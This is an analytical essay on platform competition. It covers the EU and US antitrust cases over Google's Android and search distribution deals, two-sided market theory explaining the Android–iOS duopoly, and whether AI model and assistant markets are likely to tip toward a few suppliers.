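*Status quo bias* is the tendency to stay with whatever is in place. The Commission's evidence for it included a comparison of searches on two kinds of phone in 2016. On Android devices, which came with Google Search and Chrome, people made more than 95% of their searches with Google. On Windows Mobile devices, which came with Bing, they made less than 25% with Google and more than 75% with Bing.

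A difference of 70 percentage points is too large to dismiss, but it probably exaggerates the effect of the default because the two groups had chosen different phones. Someone who bought a Windows phone in 2016 may well have liked Microsoft's products more than most people did. A fairer test would have given similar people the same phone with different default search engines.

*Google and Alphabet v Commission* (Kokott, 2025), the advisory opinion that the Court of Justice received before ruling, lists the evidence the Commission relied on besides this comparison. It included material from Google, HP, Nokia, Amazon and Mozilla, an analysis by the Russian search company Yandex, and a preinstallation deal between Microsoft and the network operator Verizon. The Commission had also compared Google's revenue from Android devices with its revenue from iPhones, and its revenue through Chrome with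 its revenue through Apple's browser, Safari. These sources have different weaknesses, and several of the companies competed with Google. Still, it would be odd if so many companies had bargained over preinstallation for years when it had little effect.

Google objected that the evidence confused preinstallation with default status. A *preinstalled* app is on the phone at the start, and a *default* app is the one the phone uses unless the user chooses another. Much of the Commission's evidence was about defaults, while the disputed clauses required preinstallation. The General Court replied that Google's own staff had not distinguished between the two. The distribution agreements also gave Google's apps prominent positions or default status along with preinstallation, so the effects were impossible to separate.

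Google's better argument was that people may have used Google Search because they thought it was better, since anyone could download a rival's app for free. The General Court found that in practice too few people downloaded rival apps to offset Google's advantage. It also saw little sign in users' Play Store ratings of rival apps that Google's quality was superior. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), Google had not shown that preference or quality alone explained what users did.

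Once the Commission had established the bias toward preinstalled apps, it did not have to work out how much of Google's share came from preinstallation and how much from a good search engine. The evidence supports the claim that preinstallation matters a great deal for search, but not a precise estimate of its effect.

Google's spending is further evidence that defaults affect what people use. It paid more than $26 billion in 2021 under distribution deals with Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Google may have paid partly to keep rivals from becoming the default, but that would also have been a waste of money if defaults made no difference.

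### Google's case for the contracts

Google argued that preinstallation was a form of payment, since phone makers got Android, the Play Store and its other apps free of charge in return for putting Google Search in front of their customers. According to Kokott's summary, Google believed this exchange gave rivals more chances to reach users than any realistic alternative would have. It wanted the Commission to compare the market with one without the preinstallation conditions, where Google might have had to charge for Android.

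The Commission answered that Google did not need the conditions to recover its costs, because it earned billions of dollars a year from the Play Store, collected valuable data from Android devices, and would have made plenty from search advertising anyway. The courts agreed that Google had not proved it needed the conditions. Kokott thought the comparison Google wanted was impossible, because Google's conduct had shaped the market for so long that nobody could credibly say what would have happened without it.

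Events after 2018 also count against the strongest version of Google's argument. Google began charging for its apps on new European phones, licensed Search and Chrome separately from the Play Store, and allowed phone makers to sell forks, but it kept publishing Android for free. So Google could give the code away without the old conditions, at least after it had won over nearly all the phone makers. It is less clear whether a newcomer in 2008 could have done the same.

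Some economists would defend the contracts as efficient. The Chicago school has long argued that a monopolist gains little by forcing customers to take a second product with the first. If a phone maker would pay at most €10 for the Play Store, Google can ask for €10 or for a favour that costs the maker €10, but not for both. On this view, a company that ties products probably does so because the bundle is cheaper or works better. Kevin Murphy, a University of Chicago economist who testified for Google in the American search case, defended its payments as the result of competition for the default position.

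The Chicago argument works best when the second market would look the same without the tie. The Commission thought the search market would look different. Search engines improve by collecting data on what people search for, and the contracts kept much of that data from Google's rivals. A company in Google's position could therefore gain more from the tie than it gave up on the Play Store, because the tie protected its search business from future competition.

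The anti-fragmentation agreements have a stronger efficiency defence. A phone maker that alters Android gets a distinctive product, but if apps stop working as a result, much of the harm falls on app developers and other phone makers. Each maker could therefore have good reason to alter Android even if all of them would be better off with one standard. A contract that binds every maker can solve this problem. Two of the companies bound by the agreements, HMD (which made Nokia-branded phones) and the German manufacturer Gigaset, supported Google in court.

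The courts rejected this defence mainly because the contracts went further than it could justify. The Commission had accepted that Google could set compatibility rules for phones carrying its apps. It objected only to the ban on incompatible phones without them. Google gave several reasons for the wider ban:

- Fragmentation could have threatened Android's survival. The General Court pointed to Android's growing market power and held that the risk could not justify denying forks every outlet.
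- Customers might have blamed Google for bad forks. The judges thought Google could have dealt with this by reserving the names "Google" and "Android" for approved phones.
- Rivals would have profited from Google's work for nothing. The judges replied that this followed from Google's own decision to publish the code.

The reply about names is convincing, because it would have addressed the confusion without keeping forks off the market. The reply about survival is weaker, because Android grew while the contracts were in force, so its growth cannot show that it would have done as well without them. Google raised this point on appeal and cited other open-source systems that had done less to prevent fragmentation. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not consider it, because the court hears appeals on points of law and this was a dispute about facts. The General Court had also declined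 to decide whether fragmentation would have been good or bad for the industry, so the economic question is still open even though Google lost the case.

### Apple had nobody to sign with

Apple never needed a distribution agreement for iOS because it makes the phones. It chooses which apps come on a new iPhone, and no other manufacturer can sell a phone with a forked version of iOS. The important contract was with Google, which paid Apple to be the default search engine in Safari.

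Google's and Apple's customers faced rather similar restrictions, but the law treated the two companies differently. Google had to impose its conditions on other companies through written agreements, which a regulator could challenge, while Apple could make the same choices internally. A rule against restrictive contracts therefore gives a platform owner some reason to make its own devices.

Authorities have challenged Apple's control in other ways. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law that sets rules for the largest platforms in advance, has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU since March 2024. In the same month, the US Department of Justice sued Apple, alleging that it monopolised smartphones, partly by limiting what rival apps and devices could do with an iPhone. The case had not yet gone to trial in September 2026, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech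 Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In Britain, the CMA designated Apple's mobile platform in 2025, which allows the regulator to impose specific requirements on the company.

### The American search ruling and Gemini

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search text advertising through exclusive distribution agreements. By the time Mehta chose remedies, chatbots had become the most likely challengers to Google's search engine. Google had its own chatbot, Gemini, and could have promoted it with the same kind of contracts.

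Mehta therefore extended the remedies to AI. The final judgment covers generative AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of 5 December 2025. That includes the Gemini app but not, for example, the AI features in Google Photos. The judgment runs for six years (Badini, 2025).

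Google asked for looser rules for Gemini than for Search, so that it could license Maps or YouTube only to companies that also distributed Gemini. It argued that none of these was a monopoly product, that Gemini had no market power, and that Microsoft did something similar with its assistant, Copilot. Judge Mehta had seen no evidence that Microsoft did this and did not think it would matter if it did. He said the rules were meant to let others compete, and that Google could not be allowed "to replay its illegal conduct" with AI.

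Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*, reproduces the restrictions from Mehta's earlier ruling of September 2025. They apply to Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and Gemini alike. Google may not:

- license any of its apps on condition that a company distributes one of these four;
- share revenue for one of its apps on condition that the company also places another;
- share revenue on condition that the company keeps one of the four for more than a year;
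- forbid a partner to distribute a rival search engine, browser or AI product at the same time.

The final judgment closed some gaps. Google may not refuse to license the Play Store to a company that declines to install Search, even if no written contract mentions the condition. Distribution contracts must end after a year, whereas Google had wanted longer ones that partners could leave annually. Each phone counts as a separate device, even if it is the same model as another, so the imaginary phone maker could put a rival assistant on 200,000 phones without losing Google's payments for the rest.

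Google may still pay for placement if the deal is not exclusive. Judge Mehta declined to ban such payments because a ban could have hurt the companies that receive them, such as Apple, according to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*. He also refused to make Google sell Chrome or show users a menu of search engines. Instead, he ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. He named OpenAI as one company that would have no trouble renewing its status as a qualified competitor each year.

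Google's permission to pay for defaults may matter most. If people rarely change a default, the company that pays most for it can win most of the users without contracts that exclude rivals. Annual contracts give rivals a regular chance to bid, but Google has more money than most of them. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that the courts left Google with its competitive weapons. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. The states that sued Google argued similarly on appeal that, without a ban on payments, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

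These rulings could still change on appeal. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to reverse the ruling that lets Google share search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding and argues that it won by competing on the merits (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

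### Siri and access to Android

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini. Those models would power a new version of Siri, the assistant that comes with every iPhone. Google's role differs from its role in the search deal, in which it pays Apple to send users to a Google product. For Siri, Google supplies a component of an Apple product, and people may never notice which company's model they are using.

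Mehta's ruling bars Google from making an exclusive contract with Apple to distribute a Google AI product on Apple's devices. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a Google model that runs inside Siri without Google's name or its own icon. This arrangement also gives Apple more control. If Apple changed suppliers, iPhone owners could keep talking to Siri as before, so most of the benefit of being preinstalled goes to Apple.

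On Android, the dispute is about what a rival assistant can do once installed. An assistant is more useful if it can start at a spoken phrase, see what is on the screen and act inside other apps. These abilities require access to the operating system, which Google controls. If Gemini has better access than its rivals, someone who switches will get a less useful assistant even if the model behind it is just as good.

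The Digital Markets Act requires Google to give competitors free and effective access to the features that its own services use. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings, with a six-month timetable, to specify what this means for AI assistants on Android. It opened parallel proceedings on how Google must share search data with competitors, including which chatbot providers qualify. The American remedies mostly do not cover access to Android features, so even if a ban on exclusive contracts helps a rival get its assistant onto a phone, the assistant may still be unable to read the screen.

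### Does preinstallation change which assistant people use?

Default settings probably steer which AI assistants people use, but there is much less evidence for this than for search. The European investigation dealt with search apps and browsers, and assistants differ from these in ways that could make defaults weaker or stronger.

ChatGPT's success is the best reason to expect defaults to have a weaker effect on which AI assistants people use. It attracted hundreds of millions of users, mostly through its own website and app, while Google and Apple already had assistants on nearly every phone. People will evidently make an effort to get an assistant that is clearly better than the one they have. But ChatGPT arrived when Siri and Google Assistant could do far less, so its success does not show what happens when the preinstalled assistant is nearly as good. Search was closer to that situation.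 The European judges thought rival search services were good enough to meet people's needs, yet people seldom switched.

Defaults could influence people's choice of AI assistant more than their choice of search engine, because some of what an assistant does depends on access to the phone. Any search engine can answer a typed query, but only an assistant with the right permissions can send a message or change a setting. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations also becomes harder to leave, which gives an advantage to whichever one a person tries first.

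Public usage figures do not show how much default settings affect use, because a count of Gemini's users can include people who chose it, people who tried it because it was there and people who opened it by accident. Comparing Gemini's use on Android phones and iPhones would be more informative, but it would have the same weakness as the comparison with Windows Mobile, because the two groups chose different phones. The best evidence would come from an experiment that gave similar people identical phones with different default assistants and followed them for several months. The experiment should also vary the assistants' access to the phone, to separate the effect of inertia from that of differences in what the assistants can do.

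### Could an open-weight developer use the same levers?

Google had power over phone makers because it controlled the Play Store and programming interfaces that they could not easily replace. Publishing Android's code did not by itself give Google that power. A developer that publishes a model's weights usually has no such product. A phone maker could install a small Qwen model without signing anything beyond the licence, and if it also installed a rival's model, Alibaba would have nothing comparable to the Play Store to withhold.

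Moonshot requires large sellers of access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement, and it could use that agreement to set further conditions, as Google did with the Play Store licence. But Moonshot can ask for much less, because a company that dislikes its terms can choose another open-weight model, whereas Google could exclude a phone maker from an app store that its customers expected to find on their phones.

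Google, which has both open and closed models, is in a stronger position than either company because it controls the operating system on most of the world's phones. If phone contracts come to decide which assistants people use, companies that already control devices or popular apps will have the advantage, whether or not they publish their weights.

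## Why did smartphones settle on two platforms?

Contracts helped Google keep its apps on Android phones, but they do not explain why Apple survived, or why Microsoft failed with a phone system that needed no licence from Google. In 2009, Nokia's Symbian and BlackBerry's system, both now defunct, ran two-thirds of smartphones sold worldwide. Sales counts from the research firm Gartner show how fast their share fell.

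| Share of smartphones sold worldwide (%) | 2009 | 2013 | Last quarter of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 3.9 | 78.4 | 81.7 |
| iOS | 14.4 | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| Symbian | 46.9 | under 1 | about 0 |
| BlackBerry | 19.9 | 1.9 | under 0.1 |
| Windows | 8.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

Economists developed their theory of markets like this one mostly by studying payment cards, game consoles and Windows. The theory explains rather well why third phone systems failed. It explains Apple less well, because Apple sells far fewer phones than its rivals combined but makes most of the profit.

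### Users want apps and developers want users

A payment card is useful only if shops accept it, and shops accept it only if customers carry it. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, call a market *two-sided* if the volume of business depends on how a platform divides its charges between two groups, as well as on the total charge. On a phone the groups are users and app developers, and each benefits when the other grows. This is a *network effect*, which means that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or more complementary products become available.

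The economist Mark Armstrong's 2006 version of the theory, which Belleflamme and Peitz (2017), in *Platform Competition*, restate, makes each group's payoff rise in a straight line with the size of the other. For phones it comes to this:

- a user gets *r* + *βA* − *P*
- a developer gets *eN* − *F*

The user values the bare phone at *r* and each of its *A* apps at *β*, and pays a price *P*. The developer earns *e* from each of the platform's *N* users and pays a fixed amount *F*, which covers the programming and any membership fee.

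Rochet and Tirole look instead at fees on each transaction, such as the commission Apple takes on digital goods. A commission lowers *e*, while a membership fee raises *F*. The difference matters most to a new platform. Peitz (2024) explains in *The Economic Theory of Two-Sided Platforms* that people hesitate to pay in advance to join a platform that may stay empty, but a commission costs a developer nothing if nobody buys.

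In Rochet and Tirole's model, the volume of business is the share of users who join multiplied by the share of developers who join. If 80% of users and 50% of developers join, 40% of the possible transactions take place. If a fee drives away all the developers, no transactions take place, however many users are willing to join. A platform may therefore do best to charge one group less than it costs to serve.

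Console makers have usually sold consoles cheaply and earned their profit from game developers. Mattel, Panasonic and Sega built technically impressive consoles that failed because they had few good games. Microsoft did the reverse on personal computers, charging users for Windows and spending heavily to help developers. IBM sold development kits for its rival system, OS/2, at about $600 each and expected to profit from them. Rochet and Tirole report that observers generally consider Microsoft's choice one reason Windows won.

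### When one platform takes the whole market

Suppose two phone platforms split users and developers evenly, and then one wins over some of the other's developers. Its phones become more attractive, so users switch to it, and the new users attract more developers. How far the split shifts depends on how strongly users and developers respond to each other.

If each percentage point of developers brings a platform half a point of users, and each point of users brings 0.8 points of developers, the effect of an early lead is limited. A gain of 10 points of developers brings 5 points of users, who bring 4 more points of developers, who bring 2 more points of users. The additions shrink, and the total gain in developers levels off at about 17 points. If each point of developers instead brings 1.5 points of users, the same 10 points bring 15 points of users, who bring 12 of developers, who bring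 18 of users, and so on until one platform has everybody.

Economists call this *tipping*. In the notation above, with the size of each group set to one, Belleflamme and Peitz's condition for tipping is *βe* > *t*₁*t*₂. Here *t*₁ and *t*₂ measure how strongly users and developers prefer one platform for reasons other than its size, such as its design or a familiar programming language. The response rates in the example are *β*/*t*₁ and *e*/*t*₂, so the market tips when their product is greater than one. If the platforms also choose their prices, stable coexistence requires the stricter condition 4*t*₁*t*₂ > (*β* + *e*)².

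Strong network effects and buyers who want similar things therefore favour a single winner. The outcome also depends on the cost of *multi-homing*, which means using several competing platforms at once. The calculation above assumes that a developer who joins one platform leaves the other. If supporting both is cheap, a platform can gain developers without its rival losing any. Once nearly every important app runs on both, attracting more users no longer brings a platform better apps, and the feedback stops.

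Expectations can also decide the outcome. Peitz notes that the same fees can support two stable outcomes, one in which both groups join and one in which neither does. A new phone system that could keep a large following may never get one, because each group waits for the other to join.

### What a third platform is worth to a developer

A hypothetical market illustrates the effect on a small platform. It has 100 million phone users, a developer earns $0.05 from each user it reaches, and supporting a platform costs the developer $1 million.

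| Platform | Users | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 million | $3 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| B | 30 million | $1.5 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| C | 10 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | −$0.5 million |

The developer writes the app for A and B and skips C. Some of C's owners want the app, so they switch platforms when they next buy a phone. If 4 million of them leave, the app would bring in only $0.3 million on C, and the developer would have even less reason to write a version for it.

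C's owner could pay developers the difference. At first this would cost $0.5 million per app, or $500 million for a thousand apps. After the 4 million users have left, the same thousand apps would cost $700 million. The subsidy works only if the apps attract enough users for developers to stay without it.

This developer breaks even on a platform with 20 million users, and the whole market brings in $5 million, enough to pay for versions on five platforms of equal size. So the cost of writing apps does not by itself limit a market to two platforms. But developers earn different amounts per user. One who earns $0.20 breaks even at 5 million users and will support C, while one who earns $0.02 needs 50 million and will write only for A. A small platform therefore tends to get the apps that earn the most per user and miss many of the others.

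The example probably overstates the value of developing for C, because it assumes that a developer who stays away loses all of C's users. Some of them would use the service on a computer, or already own a second device that runs it. Peitz describes the same calculation for shops and payment cards. A shop loses little by refusing a card if its customers will pay with another.

### Windows Phone and the other third systems

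Microsoft launched Windows Phone in late 2010 to replace Windows Mobile. Windows Mobile apps did not run on the new system, so Microsoft had to recruit developers again. Nokia adopted Windows Phone in 2011. Sales reached about 31 million phones in 2013, or 3.2% of the market. They rose to about 35 million in 2014, but the market grew faster and the share slipped to 2.8%. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion the next year, more than it had paid for the business.

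Joe Belfiore, a Microsoft executive, wrote in October 2017 that the company had paid developers and even written apps for them, but that there were too few users for most companies to invest. Microsoft's situation was almost exactly that of platform C. Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, writing for managers, treat which side to subsidise, and for how long, as a platform's crucial choice. Microsoft seems to have been right to subsidise developers, but it never reached the point where it could stop paying them.

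Microsoft was also at a disadvantage with phone makers because it charged them for Windows Phone until April 2014, while Google gave them Android for free and shared revenue with many of them. Google was also an important app developer, as the owner of YouTube and Maps, and had little to gain from writing apps that would make a rival phone system more attractive.

Still, 31 million phones a year is far more than Apple had sold when it opened the App Store in July 2008. Developers came even though there were only about 6 million iPhones. The most likely explanation is that *F* includes the profit a developer gives up by not doing other work. In 2008 a programmer who wanted to sell phone apps had few better platforms to choose from, and a simple app could do well. By 2013 the same programmer could, instead of writing a Windows Phone app, improve an app for an audience of hundreds of millions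 on Android and iOS. Windows Phone therefore needed far more users to attract developers than the iPhone had needed five years earlier.

Symbian's failure is harder to explain with a theory in which size attracts developers, because Symbian had 47% of sales in 2009. But an installed base protects a platform only if developers can make money from it. Many people bought Symbian phones for calls and messages, and installing an app was a nuisance, so although the number of users, *N*, was large, the earnings from each, *e*, were probably small.

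BlackBerry tried to avoid a shortage of apps by making its BlackBerry 10 system, released in 2013, able to run many Android apps without their developers having to rewrite them. BlackBerry 10 also failed, so a shortage of apps cannot have been the company's only trouble by then.

China has since become an exception to the two-platform pattern. American sanctions cut Huawei off from Google's services in 2019, and it built its own system, HarmonyOS, which overtook iOS in Chinese phone sales in early 2024, according to the research firm Counterpoint. Early versions of HarmonyOS ran Android apps, so Huawei could gain users first and ask developers for new versions of their apps later, when it dropped Android compatibility. Few companies could copy this, since Huawei was already one of the largest phone makers in a huge market without Google's app store.

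### Why Apple was not squeezed out

Apple was like platform B, with fewer users but still enough for developers to support it. Its users were also worth more to developers. Suppose the 30 million people on B own expensive phones and bring in $0.15 each. Together they are now worth $4.5 million to the developer, 50% more than the 60 million on A, so a developer who could pay for only one version would start with B.

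App spending has followed a similar pattern. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people spent $85.1 billion through Apple's App Store in 2021 and $47.9 billion through Google's Play Store. The Play Store figure excludes China's large Android app stores, so the gap between the two systems as a whole is smaller. But a developer outside China comparing the two stores would have seen roughly those amounts.

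The profits from phones are even more lopsided. Counterpoint estimates that Apple sold 18% of the world's smartphones in 2022, took 48% of the revenue and made 85% of the operating profit. Apple therefore earned about four times as much revenue per phone as the other makers, and about 26 times as much profit. Its share of units has since risen to about a fifth, and nearly all the rest run Android. These figures compare Apple with Samsung, Xiaomi and other phone makers. They leave out what Google earns from searches and app sales on Android, so they don't show which platform is more profitable for its owner.

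Differences between buyers kept both systems going. Apple did not make a very cheap phone, which left most of the world's buyers to Android, and many of those who could afford an iPhone liked it enough to pay more for it. In the formulas, *t*₁ was high. Armstrong and Julian Wright, in *Two-sided markets, competitive bottlenecks and exclusive contracts* (2007), study a market where buyers see the platforms as different and sellers see them as much the same. The sellers join both, and the platforms compete for buyers. Smartphones fit this description, because most people have one phone and most developers of popular apps write for both systems.

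Armstrong calls this arrangement a *competitive bottleneck*. Developers have to go through Apple to reach iPhone owners, and usually have to go through Google to reach Android users. Each company therefore has a monopoly over access to its own users. The theory predicts that the companies will charge developers high fees and pass much of the proceeds on to users through low prices.

The record supports about half of that. Apple and Google both charged a standard commission of 30% for years while competing with each other. Google also gave Android away, but Apple did not use its commissions to make iPhones cheap. The economists David Evans and Richard Schmalensee pointed out a similar difficulty with personal computers, where system makers charged users but charged developers little or nothing. Belleflamme and Peitz show that a bottleneck can produce either pattern, depending on what each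 group is worth to the other. The theory can therefore fit both cases, but this also makes prices alone poor evidence for it.

Some app developers became very rich, so Armstrong and Wright's further result, that sellers keep none of the gains from trade, is too strong for phones. A platform charges a hit app the same percentage commission as an app that barely covers its costs. If it wants both, it has to set a rate low enough for the weaker app, which leaves the hit with a large profit.

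### Can a free platform beat a paid one?

Both platforms in Armstrong's model are run for profit. In two models from 2006, a paid platform instead competes with a free one, and the two are modeled on Windows and Linux.

Economides and Katsamakas (2006), in *Two-Sided Competition of Proprietary vs. Open Source Technology Platforms*, give each platform its own applications. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the numbers of users the paid and open systems would attract if everything were free. Let *c* be the cost to a user of adopting the open system, and let *σ*, between zero and one, measure how readily users would replace one system with the other. In their model, if one company owns both the paid platform and its applications, the paid system sells more unless *a*₂ − *a*₁ is greater than (1 + *σ*)*c*. When the two systems have the same potential audience, any cost of adopting the open one puts the paid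 system ahead.

They use this to explain why Windows beat Linux on personal computers. Windows had more applications and so a larger potential audience, and Microsoft could price the system and its own applications together. The same condition favours Android on phones. Adopting Android takes very little effort because it comes installed, and its potential audience is larger because it runs on phones at every price.

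The model predicts profit less well. In this version, each system's profit equals the square of its sales, so the system with more users should also make more money. If separate companies own the paid platform and its applications, the paid system can earn more while selling less, but only if the open system sells less than 1.41 times as much, and Android outsells iOS by about four to one. The model fails mainly because, in it, both groups of users respond to prices in the same way, while iPhone buyers will pay far more than the average Android buyer. It also leaves out handset sales, where Apple makes most of its money.

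Economides and Katsamakas also predict that an open platform will have more apps than a paid one. People who pay nothing for the platform have more to spend on apps, so writing apps is more profitable. Google's store has listed more apps than Apple's for much of its history. This only weakly supports the prediction, because the count includes many apps that hardly anyone uses, and because Google takes a commission, which nobody can do on the open platform in the model.

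*Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models competition between Windows and Linux over time. In each period, a new group of buyers chooses between paying for Windows and using Linux for free. Each system becomes more valuable as more people use it, because users report faults and developers write more programs for it. Windows starts ahead, but Linux improves faster with use.

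Suppose each new Linux user improves Linux's position by twice as much as a new Windows user improves that of Windows. The price that brings Microsoft the most profit today is half of what the keenest buyer would pay, and at that price half the new buyers choose Linux. If Microsoft cared only about today's profit, it would keep charging that price and lose the market, because Linux would gain ground every period. To keep its lead, Microsoft has to sell to more than two-thirds of new buyers, so it has to charge less than a third of what the keenest would pay. In the model, a far-sighted company charges this lower price and stays ahead, however much each new user improves Linux's position, as long as the benefit of past sales does not fade too quickly.

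Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat were right that paid and free systems can coexist for a long time, but Apple did not survive in the way they describe. It had a head start on Android, lost its lead in sales in 2010 and kept charging high prices. In their model, Apple would eventually have left the market.

Two of their assumptions explain the difference. First, all buyers agree on which system is better and disagree only about how much the extra quality is worth, so nobody prefers the lower-rated system. Second, when one system gains users, the other loses applications. In practice, developers who could afford to write for both phones kept writing for the iPhone as Android grew, so Apple could let Google have the larger share without ending up like platform C.

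However, having two systems also duplicates some of the developers' work. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat find that society is sometimes better off with a Windows monopoly than with competition between Windows and Linux. Competition lowers the price of Windows and gives people who won't pay for it an alternative, but it also divides the work of outside developers. Phone developers similarly make two versions of nearly every popular app, and in the example the second version costs each developer another $1 million. A monopoly would save that money but leave users with no alternative if its owner raised prices.

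### Giving access and giving up control

Both of these models treat a platform as either open or closed. That fits neither phone system very well, since Apple lets in outside app developers and Google decides what goes into the next version of Android.

Kevin Boudreau distinguishes two ways of opening a platform in *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (2010). An owner can grant *access*, letting other companies make products that work with the platform, or give up *control* over the platform itself. Boudreau compared 21 handheld computing systems, the forerunners of smartphones, from 1990 to 2004. Granting independent hardware makers more access sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times. Giving up control as well sped it up further, but by only about a tenth as much.

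On this evidence, an owner would probably do best by letting many companies in while keeping authority over the platform. *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance* (2017), a later study of the same industry, found that most successful owners opened up to outside developers and continued to coordinate the whole system.

Android and iOS both fit Boudreau's findings. Google opened Android to phone makers, which produced thousands of different phones. Apple opened iOS only to app developers and accessory makers, and it releases a handful of iPhones a year. Google kept much of its control through the Play Store and the agreements that came with it. However, Boudreau counted new devices, and the profit figures for Android makers show that a platform can have many devices without making its phone makers much money.

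Symbian went furthest in giving up control. In February 2010 an independent foundation that Nokia had helped set up published the system's source code for anyone to use. Samsung and Sony Ericsson, which had made Symbian phones, moved to Android the same year, and Nokia chose Windows Phone in February 2011. Symbian was already losing to the iPhone and Android when the code came out, so its failure does not prove that giving up control was a mistake. But Samsung and Sony Ericsson evidently preferred a system that Google controlled, with an app store their customers wanted, to one they could have helped run.

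## Are AI models heading for the same market structure?

In the phone example, developers skipped the smallest platform because an app for it would have lost money, which gave its users a reason to leave. AI models mostly avoid this problem because adding a second model to an existing app costs far less than rewriting the app for another phone, and many people who use an app never learn which company's model it uses. A market with only two suppliers is therefore less likely, though training costs may still keep the number of leading developers small.

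### The phone example with a smaller bill

Suppose a developer sells a writing assistant that runs on one company's model, but some customers will use it only with a different model, perhaps because it is the only one their employer has approved. The developer still earns $0.05 from each user, but connecting and testing the second model costs $20,000 instead of $1 million. If 1 million people want that model, supporting it brings in $50,000, for a profit of $30,000. The developer would break even at 400,000 users, whereas the phone app needed 20 million. Even a model that appeals to 1% of a market of 100 million is worth supporting, so a small supplier has a chance to survive.

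More often, a developer adds a model to save money. An app that spends $100,000 a year on answers could save about $42,000 a year by sending half of that work to a model at a sixth of the price. It would recover the $20,000 within six months.

Both sums depend on the $20,000, which is an invented figure. Changing the code costs almost nothing, because several services offer hundreds of models through one interface. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) describes switching models on one of these services as "a one-line change".

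Most of the work comes after that line. Models make different mistakes, so someone has to rerun the old test cases and read the answers. Instructions that a team spent months tuning for one model may work worse on another. An agent has to call other programs in the right format and order, and a failure at the twentieth step is harder to find than a badly written paragraph. If the assistant keeps a history of each user's requests, the new model has to interpret notes that the old one wrote. For a bank's agent, this could well cost $200,000, which raises the break-even point to 4 million users. At $1 million, the developer would be in a similar position to a developer in the phone market.

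### Which causes of tipping are present?

Phone platforms tipped because users strongly preferred platforms with more apps, and developers strongly preferred platforms with more users. This effect is weak for AI models. A model's answers don't get better for one person just because another person uses it, and an app can reach the same customers through any of several models. Popular models do attract more tutorials, tools and derivatives, but missing those is a smaller loss than having no banking app on your phone. The theory would apply better to an assistant that ran other companies' apps, since its users and those companies would need each other. The market for assistants could then tip even if the market for models did not, and default settings would matter a great deal.

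Fixed costs favour a small number of suppliers. To use invented figures again, suppose each leading developer has to spend $10 billion a year on training, and customers together pay $50 billion a year more than it costs to run the models. That is enough to cover training for five developers. If the cost of training doubles and the $50 billion stays the same, it covers only two.

Entry has been easy except among developers of the most capable models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counts the companies on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests from apps to hundreds of models. The number of closed developers stayed at 10 from April to December 2025, while the number of open developers reached 75. The number of inference providers rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 a year later. Some of the 75 open developers only modify other companies'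 models, so fewer than 75 can train a good one from scratch.

Customers also want different things. In late 2025 no model led in every kind of work on OpenRouter. Google's models led in just over half of the categories, and Anthropic's led in programming until xAI released a fast, cheap coding model. Demirer and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. Translation scored nearly 8,000, about the same as a market split 89% to 11% between two developers. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and the market as a whole scored much lower.

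One supplier can dominate a task without dominating the market. Its dominance of the task may also be brief, since none of the ten most used models in December 2025 existed in February. Android, by contrast, has led phone sales since about 2010.

### Few customers leave, but many add

Developers kept both phone platforms supplied with apps by multi-homing, or building for more than one platform, and AI apps also use more than one model. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined two coding apps and two chat apps on OpenRouter in early 2025 and found that each used a mix of models. In the coding apps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro. An app's total could combine many users who each stick to one model, so these findings do not show that individual users switched between models.

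Microsoft's records of individual firms show that the share using more than one model on its Azure cloud rose from about 25% to nearly 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, Demirer and colleagues report. But most of those firms still did over 90% of their work with a single model, which looks more like trying out other models than dividing work among them. Azure mainly offered OpenAI's models at the time, so a firm using two models may have had only one supplier. It may also have been using Claude on another cloud, which Microsoft's records would not show.

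Large apps tend to use more models than small ones. In May 2026, most apps with over a million requests used 11 or more models, while most of the smallest used one, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). This is what we would expect from the $20,000 example, since a large app recovers the cost of testing much sooner.

A new model mostly takes users from its own predecessor or gains them without an obvious loss for other models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as fast as use of the new model rose. Use of DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly that same month without an obvious loss for any other model. These before-and-after comparisons miss some switching because the market was growing very fast. A rival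 that lost customers to a new model might have grown by 10% instead of 20%, and the comparison would still show an increase.

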